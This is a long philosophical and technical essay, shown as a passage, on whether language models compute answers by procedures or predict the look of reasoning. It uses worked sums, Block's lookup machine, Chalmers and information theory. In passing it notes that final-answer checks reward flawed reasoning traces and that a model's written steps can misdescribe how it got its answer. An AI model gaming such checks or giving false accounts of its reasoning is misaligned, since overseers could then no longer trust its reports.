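# Do Language Models Work Out Solutions or Predict What Reasoning Looks Like?

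## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are computer programs that write text, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer a question. The answer is often correct, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the model works out the answer, while others think it writes the kind of text that usually follows such a question, and that the answer is correct because most text of that kind is correct.

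Two systems can write out identical work for a sum but produce it in different ways. Suppose each receives 68 + 57, writes that 8 and 7 make 15, puts down the 5, carries the 1, adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12, and answers 125. The first system calculates the units column and uses the result to calculate the tens. The second writes what worked sums look like. Its training contained a great many of them, and a page that starts with 68 + 57 nearly always continues with a 5, a carried 1 and the number 125. The example comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who used this sum in an argument about what it is to follow a rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies that argument to language models.

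Both the imitating system and a child who adds properly use memory. The child remembers, for example, that 8 and 7 make 15. But the child also has steps that work for any two whole numbers, including pairs nobody has ever written down, while the imitating system gets a sum right only where pages usually give the correct answer.

On the predictive account, real models resemble the imitating system. What reasoning text usually looks like determines what a model writes, and the text is correct only to the extent that correct text is typical. On the generative account, a model reaches its answer by carrying out a procedure. A procedure here is a series of steps in which earlier results determine each later one, and which gives the right answer for every input in a stated range. Column addition is a procedure whose range is all pairs of whole numbers. A model could fit one account in arithmetic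 and the other in geometry, or mix the two within one answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, finds no consensus in the field and suspects that the truth is a mix.

Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, links this question to what people can trust AI to do and how closely they need to supervise it. Someone who knows that a system works out sums by adding can give it a new sum with some confidence, but someone who knows only that its last thousand answers were right has to ask whether the new sum resembles the earlier ones.

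### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and numbers also enter the model as tokens. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller probabilities for other words. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it appends the word and feeds the longer text back into the model, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end of the reply.

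A model produces a worked sum in the same way. When the text so far reads "68 + 57. Units: 8 + 7 =", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "15". The program appends it, and a few tokens later the text also includes "carry 1". The carried 1 is then part of the model's input when it reaches the tens column, but the text alone doesn't show whether the model uses it.

A neural network turns the input text into probabilities. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers, which multiply their inputs by stored numbers, called parameters, and pass the results to the next layer. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. The parameters stay the same while the model writes, so the probabilities at each step depend on those fixed numbers and the text so far.

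Both of the systems in the opening example could run on this loop. A network that adds can give the right digits a probability close to 1, and a network that has only learned what worked sums look like can output exactly the same probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin remark that answering a question and following an instruction are both "just predicting tokens". This is true of every such model's output, but it does not favour the predictive account, which is a claim about how the model produces the probabilities.

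### How training shapes the text

Training sets a model's parameters, and the longest part of training is next-token prediction. Developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, they adjust the parameters so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. A model can learn a little mathematics from seeing "The square root of 4 is" followed by "2". A page of homework solutions gives it practice at predicting every digit of a sum, including the carried digits.

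A model with only this training is a base model. It continues the text it is given, which often means not following the instructions in it. Jurafsky and Martin give two examples from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. A prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." A prompt to translate "The small dog" into French produced "The small dog crossed the road." Both outputs are plausible next lines in some document, but neither does the task. The predictive account fits these cases very well, but they don't show how a base model handles a sum when the text does lead it to give an answer.

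Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the predictive account does not follow from the training task, since a model trained to predict may do more than predict. It compares models with people, whose brains, on one influential theory in neuroscience, also learn by predicting what they will sense next. A child learns addition partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", yet the child still carries the one when working on a sum. If the comparison holds, we cannot tell from the training task whether a model does sums by adding or by some other mechanism.

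Developers then teach the base model to respond. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good replies, such as a Spanish sentence followed by its English translation. In preference alignment, they show it pairs of replies, one marked as better, and make the better kind more likely. The training that follows these two stages matters more for the present question because it bears directly on written reasoning.

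The text a model writes before its answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to produce an early form of it, which they called a scratchpad. Their example adds 29 and 57. One line records that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, the next records that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and then comes the answer, 86. They tried this because a network has a fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer at once does the same amount of computation for a long sum as for a short one. Writing out the steps lets the model do more computation for longer sums and gives it somewhere to keep intermediate results. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models that wrote out the steps solved such sums, while models trained on answers alone failed at every size tested.

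Those models had to learn the layout of the steps from purpose-made examples. In 2022 researchers found that a prompt could produce something similar in ordinary language models, which did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when they were shown some written-out reasoning or just asked to think step by step. Reasoning models are trained to write a long trace before answering, without any such prompt. They began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, according to *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, so outside researchers who want to study traces closely depend largely on open models, which are usually weaker.

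Much of the training of reasoning models is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. Jurafsky and Martin give a school problem as an example. Herman feeds the birds half a cup of food every morning and half a cup every afternoon through December, January and February. How many cups does he need? The three months have 31 + 31 + 28 = 90 days, so at one cup a day he needs 90 cups. During training the model writes several attempts, a program compares the final number in each with 90, and an update to the parameters makes the attempts that match more likely.

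Next-token prediction favours text that resembles what people wrote, including their mistakes, while reinforcement learning on checked answers favours text that reaches the correct answer, even if nobody has written anything like it. The simplest check covers only the final number, so an attempt that gives February 30 days and December 29 still reaches 90 and receives the same reward as a sound one.

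### The dispute in 2026

The July essay in Quanta Magazine appeared two months after an OpenAI reasoning model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Its author found nobody who denied that such models produce correct and significant results, but researchers disagreed about how. Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, summarized what researchers know in three points: writing a trace improves the answers, the trace does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and much of its text is useless and can be removed. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubted that the traces record reasoning at all. His working hypothesis is that models perform "approximate retrieval", producing an answer by blending stored material that resembles the problem, and that the trace helps in the way that mumbling to oneself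 can jog the memory. Most of the time, he said, models "probably are not learning the algorithm". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed, saying of the unit distance proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Apple researchers had earlier reported that reasoning models collapse on some fairly simple tasks. Bubeck called those results wrong and attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He also thought it more productive to discuss what models can do than to argue over why they can do it.

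On October 6, OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. The next day, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system could be either a real step towards general AI or a clever use of synthetic training data and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In the second case, it would not work outside fields where a machine can check the answer. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method and its failures for anyone to tell which it was.

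### What "generative" means here

The word "generative" has two other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. Generative AI is simply AI that produces text, code, speech or images, and every chatbot belongs to it. In statistics, a generative model is one that describes how whole pieces of data are distributed, so that one can draw new examples from it. A generative spam filter, for instance, models what spam and ordinary messages look like, while its rival, a discriminative filter, models only the chance that a given message is spam. A language model is generative in the statistical sense too, because its next-token probabilities multiply together into a probability for a whole text of *n* tokens:

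P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin call a network predictive when it returns probabilities and generative when it is sampled repeatedly, so the same network can be both. The generative account is a different kind of claim, about where a correct answer comes from. It is false of the imitating system that wrote 125, even though that system is generative AI and a statistician would call it a generative model.

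Neither account implies anything about consciousness. A pocket calculator carries out a procedure for addition, but hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. The essay *Against LLM Reductionism* also sets the question of awareness aside. It treats phrases such as "pattern matching" and "look-up tables" as claims about what models can do, and argues that they describe language models badly.

Whether a model thinks like a human is a further question. A computer chip adds in binary, without the columns that children learn at school, but it is still adding. Bubeck therefore claims more than the generative account needs when he says that the model reasons as a human would. Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and such a mechanism can still be a procedure that gives the right answer.

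## What it means to carry out a procedure, and what it means to predict its form

A chip that adds in binary and a child who adds in columns both carry out a procedure, while the imitating system that wrote 125 does not. All three give the same answer, so the difference must lie in how they reach it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists studied this difference long before language models existed, and their work provides most of what we need to write a testable definition.

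### A machine that stores every reply

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that converses sensibly for an hour without working anything out. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing them all and keeping those in which one party's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine searches this list for conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the reply it contains. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

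Block aimed the example at the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. The argument runs as follows:

1. The list is finite, so such a machine is logically possible.
2. The machine would reply sensibly to whatever anyone typed, including remarks that nobody ever makes to it. It therefore has the capacity in question.
3. The machine has no intelligence. It only searches a list, and if it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun.
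4. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

Block supports premise 3 with the example of Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only relaying each one's moves to the other. Anyone who learns this stops crediting Jones with the brilliance. Some dispute the premise or the conclusion Block drew from it. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends the view that thinking depends only on how a brain's outputs follow from its inputs, whatever the wiring in between. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour.

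The question about language models requires only a weaker premise, and neither objection applies to it. Suppose the list contains sums instead of conversations. The machine looks up 68 + 57 and returns 125 without adding 8 and 7 or carrying the 1. We can say that it does not add without deciding whether it is intelligent.

The example also doesn't count against every machine that owes its abilities to people. Block remarks that children owe much of their intelligence to their parents, but that the intelligence is still theirs. His machine is unintelligent because it does so little with its list, and it would be just as unintelligent if the list had arisen by cosmic accident. A language model that learned addition from text written by people could likewise be doing the addition itself.

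### How large the table would have to be

Block expected readers to object that his machine could never exist. On a rough count, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation takes about a hundred sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. That reply does not support the view that actual language models work by looking things up, because actual models can store only a limited amount.

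There are 9 × 10¹⁹ twenty-digit numbers, so a table of the sums of all pairs needs about 8 × 10³⁹ entries, or half that if each pair is stored in only one order. Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, so each would have to store about 2 × 10²⁸ sums. If a model of that size reliably adds twenty-digit numbers, it does not have a full table. Column addition works for numbers of any length with a hundred stored facts, one for each pair of digits, and a rule for carrying.

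The count does not rule out a collection of shortcuts that each cover part of the range. Block himself suggested that a machine might converse as well as most people by using a fairly small store of replies and tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot. ELIZA took about two hundred lines of code and worked mostly by spotting key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could ask what else came to mind about their father.

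Tricks of this kind also work for sums. To add 68 and 57, you can use the last digits to see that the answer ends in 5 and a rough estimate to place it in the 120s, so it must be 125. This works whenever the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers. With twenty-digit numbers, an estimate that good is about as hard to get as the sum itself. On sums that long, a system with cruder estimates would get the first few digits and the last one right but make errors in the middle. Testing it on two-digit sums would not reveal this.

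### Matching answers and matching steps

Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also go through the same steps. *On Fodor's Distinction Between Strong and Weak Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (Rosenberg and Mackintosh, 1973) credited the distinction to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn later made it central to his theory of the mind. A full table of sums is weakly but not strongly equivalent to a child who always adds correctly.

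In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn points out that computers routinely do arithmetic in ways that no school teaches, so a program that gives the same answers as a person does not necessarily explain how the person got them. He illustrates this with an imaginary box that sends English in Morse code as electrical pulses. A double pulse (*i*) usually comes before a single pulse (*e*), but the order reverses after a certain longer pattern (*c*), following the spelling rule "i before e except after c". An engineer could easily build a model that reproduces this regularity, but would learn almost nothing about the box from it. The regularity comes from English spelling and would disappear if the box sent German, even with the same wiring. A regularity in a language model's reasoning text might similarly come from the way people write up solutions.

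Evidence about steps is harder to get than evidence about answers. *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of Pylyshyn's 1984 book, reviews several kinds. People can say what they are thinking while they solve a problem, though they leave steps out and sometimes rationalize afterwards. Their errors can be more informative. Researchers who studied children's subtraction traced seemingly random mistakes to a large set of detailed rules. A child who writes 52 − 17 = 45, for instance, may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Speed can also provide evidence. In one of Pylyshyn's examples, a calculator takes longer to find the logarithms of large numbers than of small ones but is especially fast with the logarithm of 1, perhaps because it stores that answer and calculates the rest. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that such evidence is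 not enough, and that choosing between computational models of the mind also requires research on the brain.

The generative account is true only if a language model is strongly equivalent to some procedure for the task, though not necessarily a human one. Anyone who makes this claim has to specify the procedure in enough detail. Pylyshyn quotes a warning from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that if the steps in a theory are too large, the real problem solving may happen inside one of them. For example, "Read the problem, solve it, write down the answer" is too coarse because it describes both the child and the table of sums.

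### Steps that did not happen

Even a complete record of steps covers only one run, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains why one run is not enough to show that a system carries out a procedure. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that a rock runs every simple program. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's exact physical state never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so one can label its condition during the first minute A, during the second B, during the third A, and so on. Under these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the program requires.

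Chalmers replied that these labels fit only what happened in those seven minutes. To implement the program, a system must be such that if it were in state A, it would go to B, however it came to be in A. This must hold for every transition in the program, including those that a particular run never uses. Putnam had shown only that the rock matches a trace of the program. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, sets out to establish only this weaker claim about traces. A worked sum on a page is also a trace. It shows a carried 1 followed by a 12, but not what would have followed a carried 0.

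Correct answers to every possible input would not show which procedure a machine carries out either. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero for any number with one that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. Their outputs are always the same, but only the second machine tests for primes. Chalmers found, contrary to his intuitions, that his requirement about unused transitions could not distinguish the two as long as it treated each internal state as an undivided whole. Under that requirement, the first machine counts as a prime tester once someone adds a record of its past inputs and a simple dial, and a giant lookup table like Block's might count as one too.

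Chalmers's remedy was to divide the state into parts. In column addition, these would include the digits already written and the current carry. Each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system that can vary independently and that affects the others as the rules prescribe. A fake can still meet this requirement if every part records the state of all the others, but with three parts it becomes about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger within a hundred steps. Chalmers also suspected that requiring each part to have its own region might be too strict. That doubt matters for neural networks because they can spread one value over many units. However, if researchers can label a network's states freely enough, they might find almost any algorithm in it.

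### Three conditions for carrying out a procedure

These arguments can be combined into a test. A model carries out a procedure on a task, over a stated range, if it meets three conditions:

- *Presence:* while the model produces its answer, the intermediate results that the procedure calls for exist somewhere, in the text or in the network's internal activity.
- *Dependence:* changing one of these results changes later ones in the way the procedure prescribes, and leaves the rest alone.
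- *Range:* presence and dependence hold for every input in the stated range, including inputs that came up in neither training nor testing.

For 68 + 57, presence requires a carried 1. To check dependence, an experimenter changes the 1 to 0 before the model adds the tens. A model that adds column by column will then compute 6 + 5 + 0 = 11 and answer 115. If the model still answers 125, it did not rely on the digit in the text. It may have computed the carry internally, or detected the change and corrected it, so the experimenter would have to find the carry inside the network and change it there. Range requires the same result for, say, all sums of up to twenty digits, including those like 99,999,999 + 1, where the carry runs through every column.

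The table of sums fails the presence test. A system that copies the look of worked sums can pass that test because it writes the carried 1, but still fail the dependence test. Combining the estimate with the last digit is also a procedure, but only over a short range.

Block's machine is an awkward case for this test. It responds to the whole conversation so far, and a large enough version could hold an entry for every altered page as well as every ordinary one. Given the page with the carried 0, it would look up 115. Its text would meet all three conditions, and we could tell that it was looking up answers only from its impossible size or by examining how it works inside.

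Finite tests alone cannot establish the range of inputs a model can handle, since Kripke's invented operation "quus" agrees with addition on every sum tried so far and differs on a later one. Requiring perfect accuracy would also be too strict, because both children and models make mistakes. Saying that a model would add numbers of any length if it made no mistakes is already a claim about its mechanism. Block made the same point about the claim that people could perhaps converse for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. That claim distinguishes memory from the rest of the mind, so it describes more than behaviour.

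### What the predictive account claims

On the predictive account, the probabilities a model gives at each step depend on which training texts the text so far resembles and how those texts usually continued. A correct intermediate result affects these probabilities only through what writers typically put after it. If this is right, researchers should find that accuracy falls as problems become less typical, even when the steps are the same. The model should also repeat mistakes that are typical in such texts. Changing a carried digit should change the answer only if training texts with the new digit usually continue differently.

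The account works only if "typical" is measured without reference to correctness. If typical text is whatever a competent mathematician would write next, then a system that always adds correctly also writes typical text, and the account rules nothing out. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the measure in advance, for example by counting how often a sum and its parts occur in the training data.

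The claim that language models predict what reasoning looks like differs from the complaints that they memorize or imitate, though people often confuse them. Using memory doesn't distinguish prediction from carrying out a procedure, since a predictive system can write a new page by blending similar ones, and a child uses memory when adding. Imitation concerns how a system acquired a skill, and children who copy long division from a teacher can divide afterwards.

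A model can carry out a procedure and still describe it falsely. It might find 125 from the last digit and an estimate, for example, and then report that it carried the 1. A system that understands nothing may or may not be carrying out a procedure. Block mentions a man who recites memorized replies in Chinese without knowing the language. He isn't working anything out, but a pocket calculator does add, even though it understands nothing either.

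### A pupil, an actor and a friend

Carrying out a procedure takes little understanding, as a pupil doing long division by rote shows. To divide 952 by 7, she writes 1 with 2 left over, brings down the 5 to make 25, writes 3 with 4 left over, brings down the 2 to make 42, and writes 6. The answer is 136. She doesn't know why she brings digits down, but she writes out the remainders and works from them. If a classmate secretly changes the first remainder from 2 to 3, she continues from 35 and gets 150 with 2 left over. She can also divide numbers she has never seen, so she meets all three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* likewise explains what it is for a function to be computable in terms of applying a rote procedure, and gives column addition as an example.

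An actor playing a mathematician might write a valid proof on a blackboard from memory. A logician in the audience couldn't tell from the board alone whether the actor had worked the proof out or memorized it. If a stagehand changed a 2 to a 3 in one line, the actor would still write the same next line. Someone reasoned when writing the script, but the actor only passes on the result, as Jones did with the chess moves.

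Predicting an answer can involve carrying out a procedure. Suppose Ana wants to predict what her friend Ben will answer to 68 + 57. Ben is good at sums, so she adds the numbers herself and predicts 125. If she knew that Ben always forgets to carry, she would leave out the carry and predict 115. Leaving out the carry would be a good way to predict Ben's answer but a bad way to add, so a claim that someone carries out a procedure has to say which task the procedure is for.

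Block was less willing to treat simulated thinking as thinking. He imagined a robot that contains a theory of your psychology. When asked for your favourite philosopher, the robot deduces from the theory that you would answer "Heraclitus". Block doubted that such deductions amount to having your thoughts. The doubt is weaker for sums. If the robot works step by step through a description of how you add, it has to represent your carry (presence) and use it to find your next digit (dependence).

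### Does imitated reasoning count?

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, count a system as reasoning if it solves problems or arrives at something new through its "own intellectual capacity". They hold that such reasoning can be purely behavioural. Reasoning models solve problems by imitating a person thinking aloud, testing the paths they have written and correcting themselves. People often work like this too, when they use a shortcut they learned by practice and could not justify. Kempt and Lavie therefore want to retire the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for systems that string likely words together without grasping their meaning. They concede that the models lack understanding and common sense, and that their reasoning is brittle.

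The rote pupil supports Kempt and Lavie on two points: a system can learn to reason by imitation, and it can reason without understanding. But because their definition includes the word "own", behaviour alone can't satisfy it. Block's machine and the actor also produce solutions, and we can't tell whether those solutions come from their own capacity without knowing how they produced them. Kempt and Lavie concede as a weakness that a single wrong step affects everything after it, but this may even support their case. A wrong carry spoils a sum because the later steps use it, as dependence requires. A predictive system might also make further errors after a mistake, since pages with one error often contain more. It is therefore more useful to check whether the wrong answer is the one the procedure would give after that mistake, such as 115 after the altered carry.

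*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Common definitions describe reasoning as logical, systematic thinking, which Højer argues does not fit how language models learn and produce text. Mathematically, a model is a Markov kernel, a function from texts of limited length to next-token probabilities. Training brings these probabilities close to the frequencies in a body of text, but the training objective does not enforce the rules of logic. On this view, output that looks logical reflects regularities in the data.

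Højer proposes two ways to measure how closely a model keeps to logic. One compares the model's probabilities before and after a change t that preserves the logic of a text, such as swapping one name for another:

distance(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

A small ε means that irrelevant changes hardly affect the output. The other concerns a statement y that follows from x by a logical rule:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

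Given "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet", a model with a small δ almost always continues with "the street is wet".

Højer is right that the format of a trace is no evidence of a logical process and that next-token prediction does not guarantee one, but a model could still carry one out. Describing the model as a Markov kernel cannot count against the generative account, because that description fits any program that reads a limited amount of text and returns probabilities, including one that adds in columns and gives each correct digit a probability of 1. Both measurements also concern only outputs, so a large enough lookup table could score perfectly on them. Højer accepts that they would show at most how stable the function is.

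Next-token training scores a model only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the objective does not specify the mechanism. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is that probability. A table and an adder that both give the correct token a probability of 0.99 each receive a penalty of about 0.01. Reinforcement learning on checked answers also gives them the same reward for the same answer if the check covers only the final number. Training may still lead to one mechanism more often than the other, since a network has limited capacity and some mechanisms may be easier to learn. Højer plans an experiment that could investigate this by training small models on artificial data with a known logical structure.

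Kempt and Lavie write about reasoning models as a class, and Højer about language models in general. The three conditions apply to narrower claims that a particular model carries out a particular procedure on a given task and over a given range. Even Pylyshyn's calculator would need separate verdicts for the logarithm of 1 and the other logarithms. One language model might recall that 7 × 8 is 56, add twenty-digit numbers by carrying, and write out Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes the way the actor would. We can therefore infer little about one of these tasks from evidence about another.

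## Whether predicting reasoning well requires reasoning

Some researchers argue that a model can't predict correct reasoning on new problems without reasoning. For example, a web page might show the sum of two twenty-digit numbers that nobody has added before. A good predictor must give a high probability to each digit of the answer. The answer appears on no other page, and knowing how people usually write sums is almost no help in finding it, so a predictor that reliably gets the digits right must have calculated them. If this argument holds, the predictive account would turn into the generative account as models improve, and researchers would not need to examine models task by task once the models predict well enough.

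Next-token training rewards the calculation through its penalty of −log *p* for each token. Suppose an answer has twenty digits, each a single token, and a model uses shortcuts that find only the first three and the last, so it has to guess the other sixteen. If it gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3 per guess, or about 37 for the whole answer. For a model that does the addition and gives every correct digit a probability of 0.99, the total is about 0.2. But long sums are rare. If one token in a million is a digit in such an answer, learning to add lowers the average penalty by only about two millionths, and training may reduce it more by improving other predictions.

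### The last page of a detective novel

The best-known version of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. He gave it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, in March 2023, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4 (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word, which is the culprit's name. Sutskever argued that a model can get better at this only by understanding the story better. He called text a projection of the world, and said that a network which predicts it accurately learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

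Sutskever had some evidence. Before the GPT models, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units came to track whether a review was positive or negative. Models trained only on text also treat red as more similar to orange than to blue, although they have never seen a colour. Huang suggested that naming the murderer takes a fair amount of reasoning. Sutskever replied more cautiously that reasoning isn't a well-defined concept, and that the models' reasoning was not yet at the level of some of their other abilities.

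The novel is a weaker example than the long sum because a reader can beat chance without following a single clue. With five suspects, a blind guess is right one time in five, but a reader who has noticed that the culprit is often a helpful person who appears early can do better. According to the predictive account, models work in just this way. The middle digits of a long sum offer no such hints. The review network differs from both examples because a reviewer's mood affects words throughout the review. Tracking that mood therefore improves many predictions per review, while the ability to solve murders improves the prediction of only one word per book.

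### Predicting a writer and being one

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer can pick 83 and 97, multiply them, and put 8,051 in front. A predictor gets 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict the 83. With very large primes, multiplying is still easy, but factoring becomes so hard that much of today's encryption relies on it.

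The gap between what it takes to write a text and what it takes to predict it can be just as wide when the text reports real events. Scientists who write up an experiment only have to report what happened, but a predictor has to work out the result in advance. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same point with doctors who write case histories of a new disease they don't understand. To predict how each case turns out, a model would need to grasp something about the disease that the doctors had missed.

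Mistakes in a text also take work to predict. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who plays you so well that she makes your mistakes at the right moments. She doesn't have to be as error-prone as you, just as Ana could add perfectly well while predicting that Ben would forget to carry. So a model's wrong answers don't prove that it can't find the right ones. Predicting text perfectly also doesn't produce perfect reasoning. If one in five worked solutions to some type of problem contains the same error, a perfect predictor that writes by drawing from its own probabilities will make that error one time in five.

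Yudkowsky concluded that the task of GPT models is harder than being a human. Readers disputed this in the discussion headed *GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors*. One pointed out that the brain also predicts, for example what the eyes will register next, and that nobody does this perfectly either. Which task is harder therefore depends on how well each must be done. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the claim that models trained on human text can't learn abilities that humans lack. The more serious objection came from another reader, who saw no reason to think that networks of realistic size, with realistic amounts of data, could ever predict so well. The factoring example shows what a perfect score would take, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models won't achieve it for primes of any significant size.

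Another objection in that discussion, which a reader attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that errors multiply when a model trained to predict human text has to continue its own. If the model writes in a chess commentary that the queen was captured when it is still on the board, the text no longer resembles anything in a chess book, and the model carries on as if the statement were true. A model could therefore be good at predicting human reasoning but bad at producing it. Other readers replied that people also make slips and go back to fix them. Reasoning models now correct themselves in this way over long traces, but they were also trained on their own attempts through reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that next-token prediction would have been enough.

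### How much memory predicting takes

A field of physics called computational mechanics has an exact version of the comparison. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, introduce it with a mouse that has to produce an escape path and a fox that has to predict it. They model both as machines that move between internal states, where the current state is all that a machine retains of the past. The memory a machine uses is the average information in its state, measured in bits:

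H = −Σ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the share of time the machine spends in state *i*. A machine that spends half its time in each of two states stores 1 bit, and one that almost never leaves a single state stores close to 0 bits.

A predictor must give the exact probability of everything that could follow the past. The smallest one puts two pasts into the same state whenever they imply the same probabilities for every possible future. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, note that this minimal predictor is unique. Its memory is written C_μ. A generator has an easier job, since it only has to produce symbols with the right probabilities. The memory of the smallest generator is C_g. A last quantity, E, is the information that the past and the future share. Riechers and Crutchfield (2018), in *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I*, give the order of the three:

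E ≤ C_g ≤ C_μ

A generator must store at least E, because any information the past shares with the future has to pass through the generator's state. C_g can't exceed C_μ, because any predictor can also generate by drawing each symbol from its own predictions, as language models do when they write.

The two sides of the inequalities can differ greatly. For example, a slightly sticky coin repeats its previous result with probability 0.55 and switches with probability *p* = 0.45. To predict the next toss, a machine has to store whether the last one was heads or tails. Each happens half the time, so C_μ is 1 bit. But knowing the last toss barely helps predict the next, so E is only about 0.007 bits.

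A generator devised by the mathematician Löhr produces the same tosses with less memory. It has three states:

- In the *fair* state, where it spends 0.9 of its time, it tosses a fair coin.
- In the *heads* state (0.05 of its time), it always produces heads.
- In the *tails* state (0.05 of its time), it always produces tails.

After producing heads, the machine enters the heads state with probability 0.1 and the fair state with probability 0.9. Heads therefore follows heads with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, as it should. Tails works the same way. The machine stores

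−(0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.57 bits.

Ruebeck and colleagues proved that even Löhr's machine isn't the smallest. By their formulas, a two-state generator needs about 0.44 bits. It usually tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.45, and occasionally produces heads without tossing.

Both generators save memory by fixing some results before they output them. When Löhr's machine enters the heads state, the next toss will be heads, but someone who has seen only the earlier tosses can't know this. Similarly, a novelist who chooses the murderer before writing the first chapter knows something the reader doesn't.

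The theorem supports Yudkowsky's claim that predicting a source can take more than being one, but only in a narrow sense. A "generator" is anything that samples with the right probabilities, so a machine that looked up every symbol in a table could qualify without carrying out a procedure in the sense of the generative account. The theorem also measures memory, not computing time, and factoring is hard because of the computing time it takes. It describes the best possible machines, which training may not find. It fits transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, only loosely, because a transformer can look back at the whole text at each step and doesn't have to keep the last toss in memory.

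### Beliefs about a hidden source

Someone watching Löhr's machine can't see its state but can work out how likely each state is. After heads, the probabilities are 0.1 for the heads state, 0.9 for the fair state and 0 for the tails state. After tails, they are 0, 0.9 and 0.1. Riechers and Crutchfield give the general rule for updating such beliefs:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η lists the current probabilities of the hidden states. For each pair of states, the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that a source in the first state produces the symbol *x* and moves to the second. Dividing by the denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

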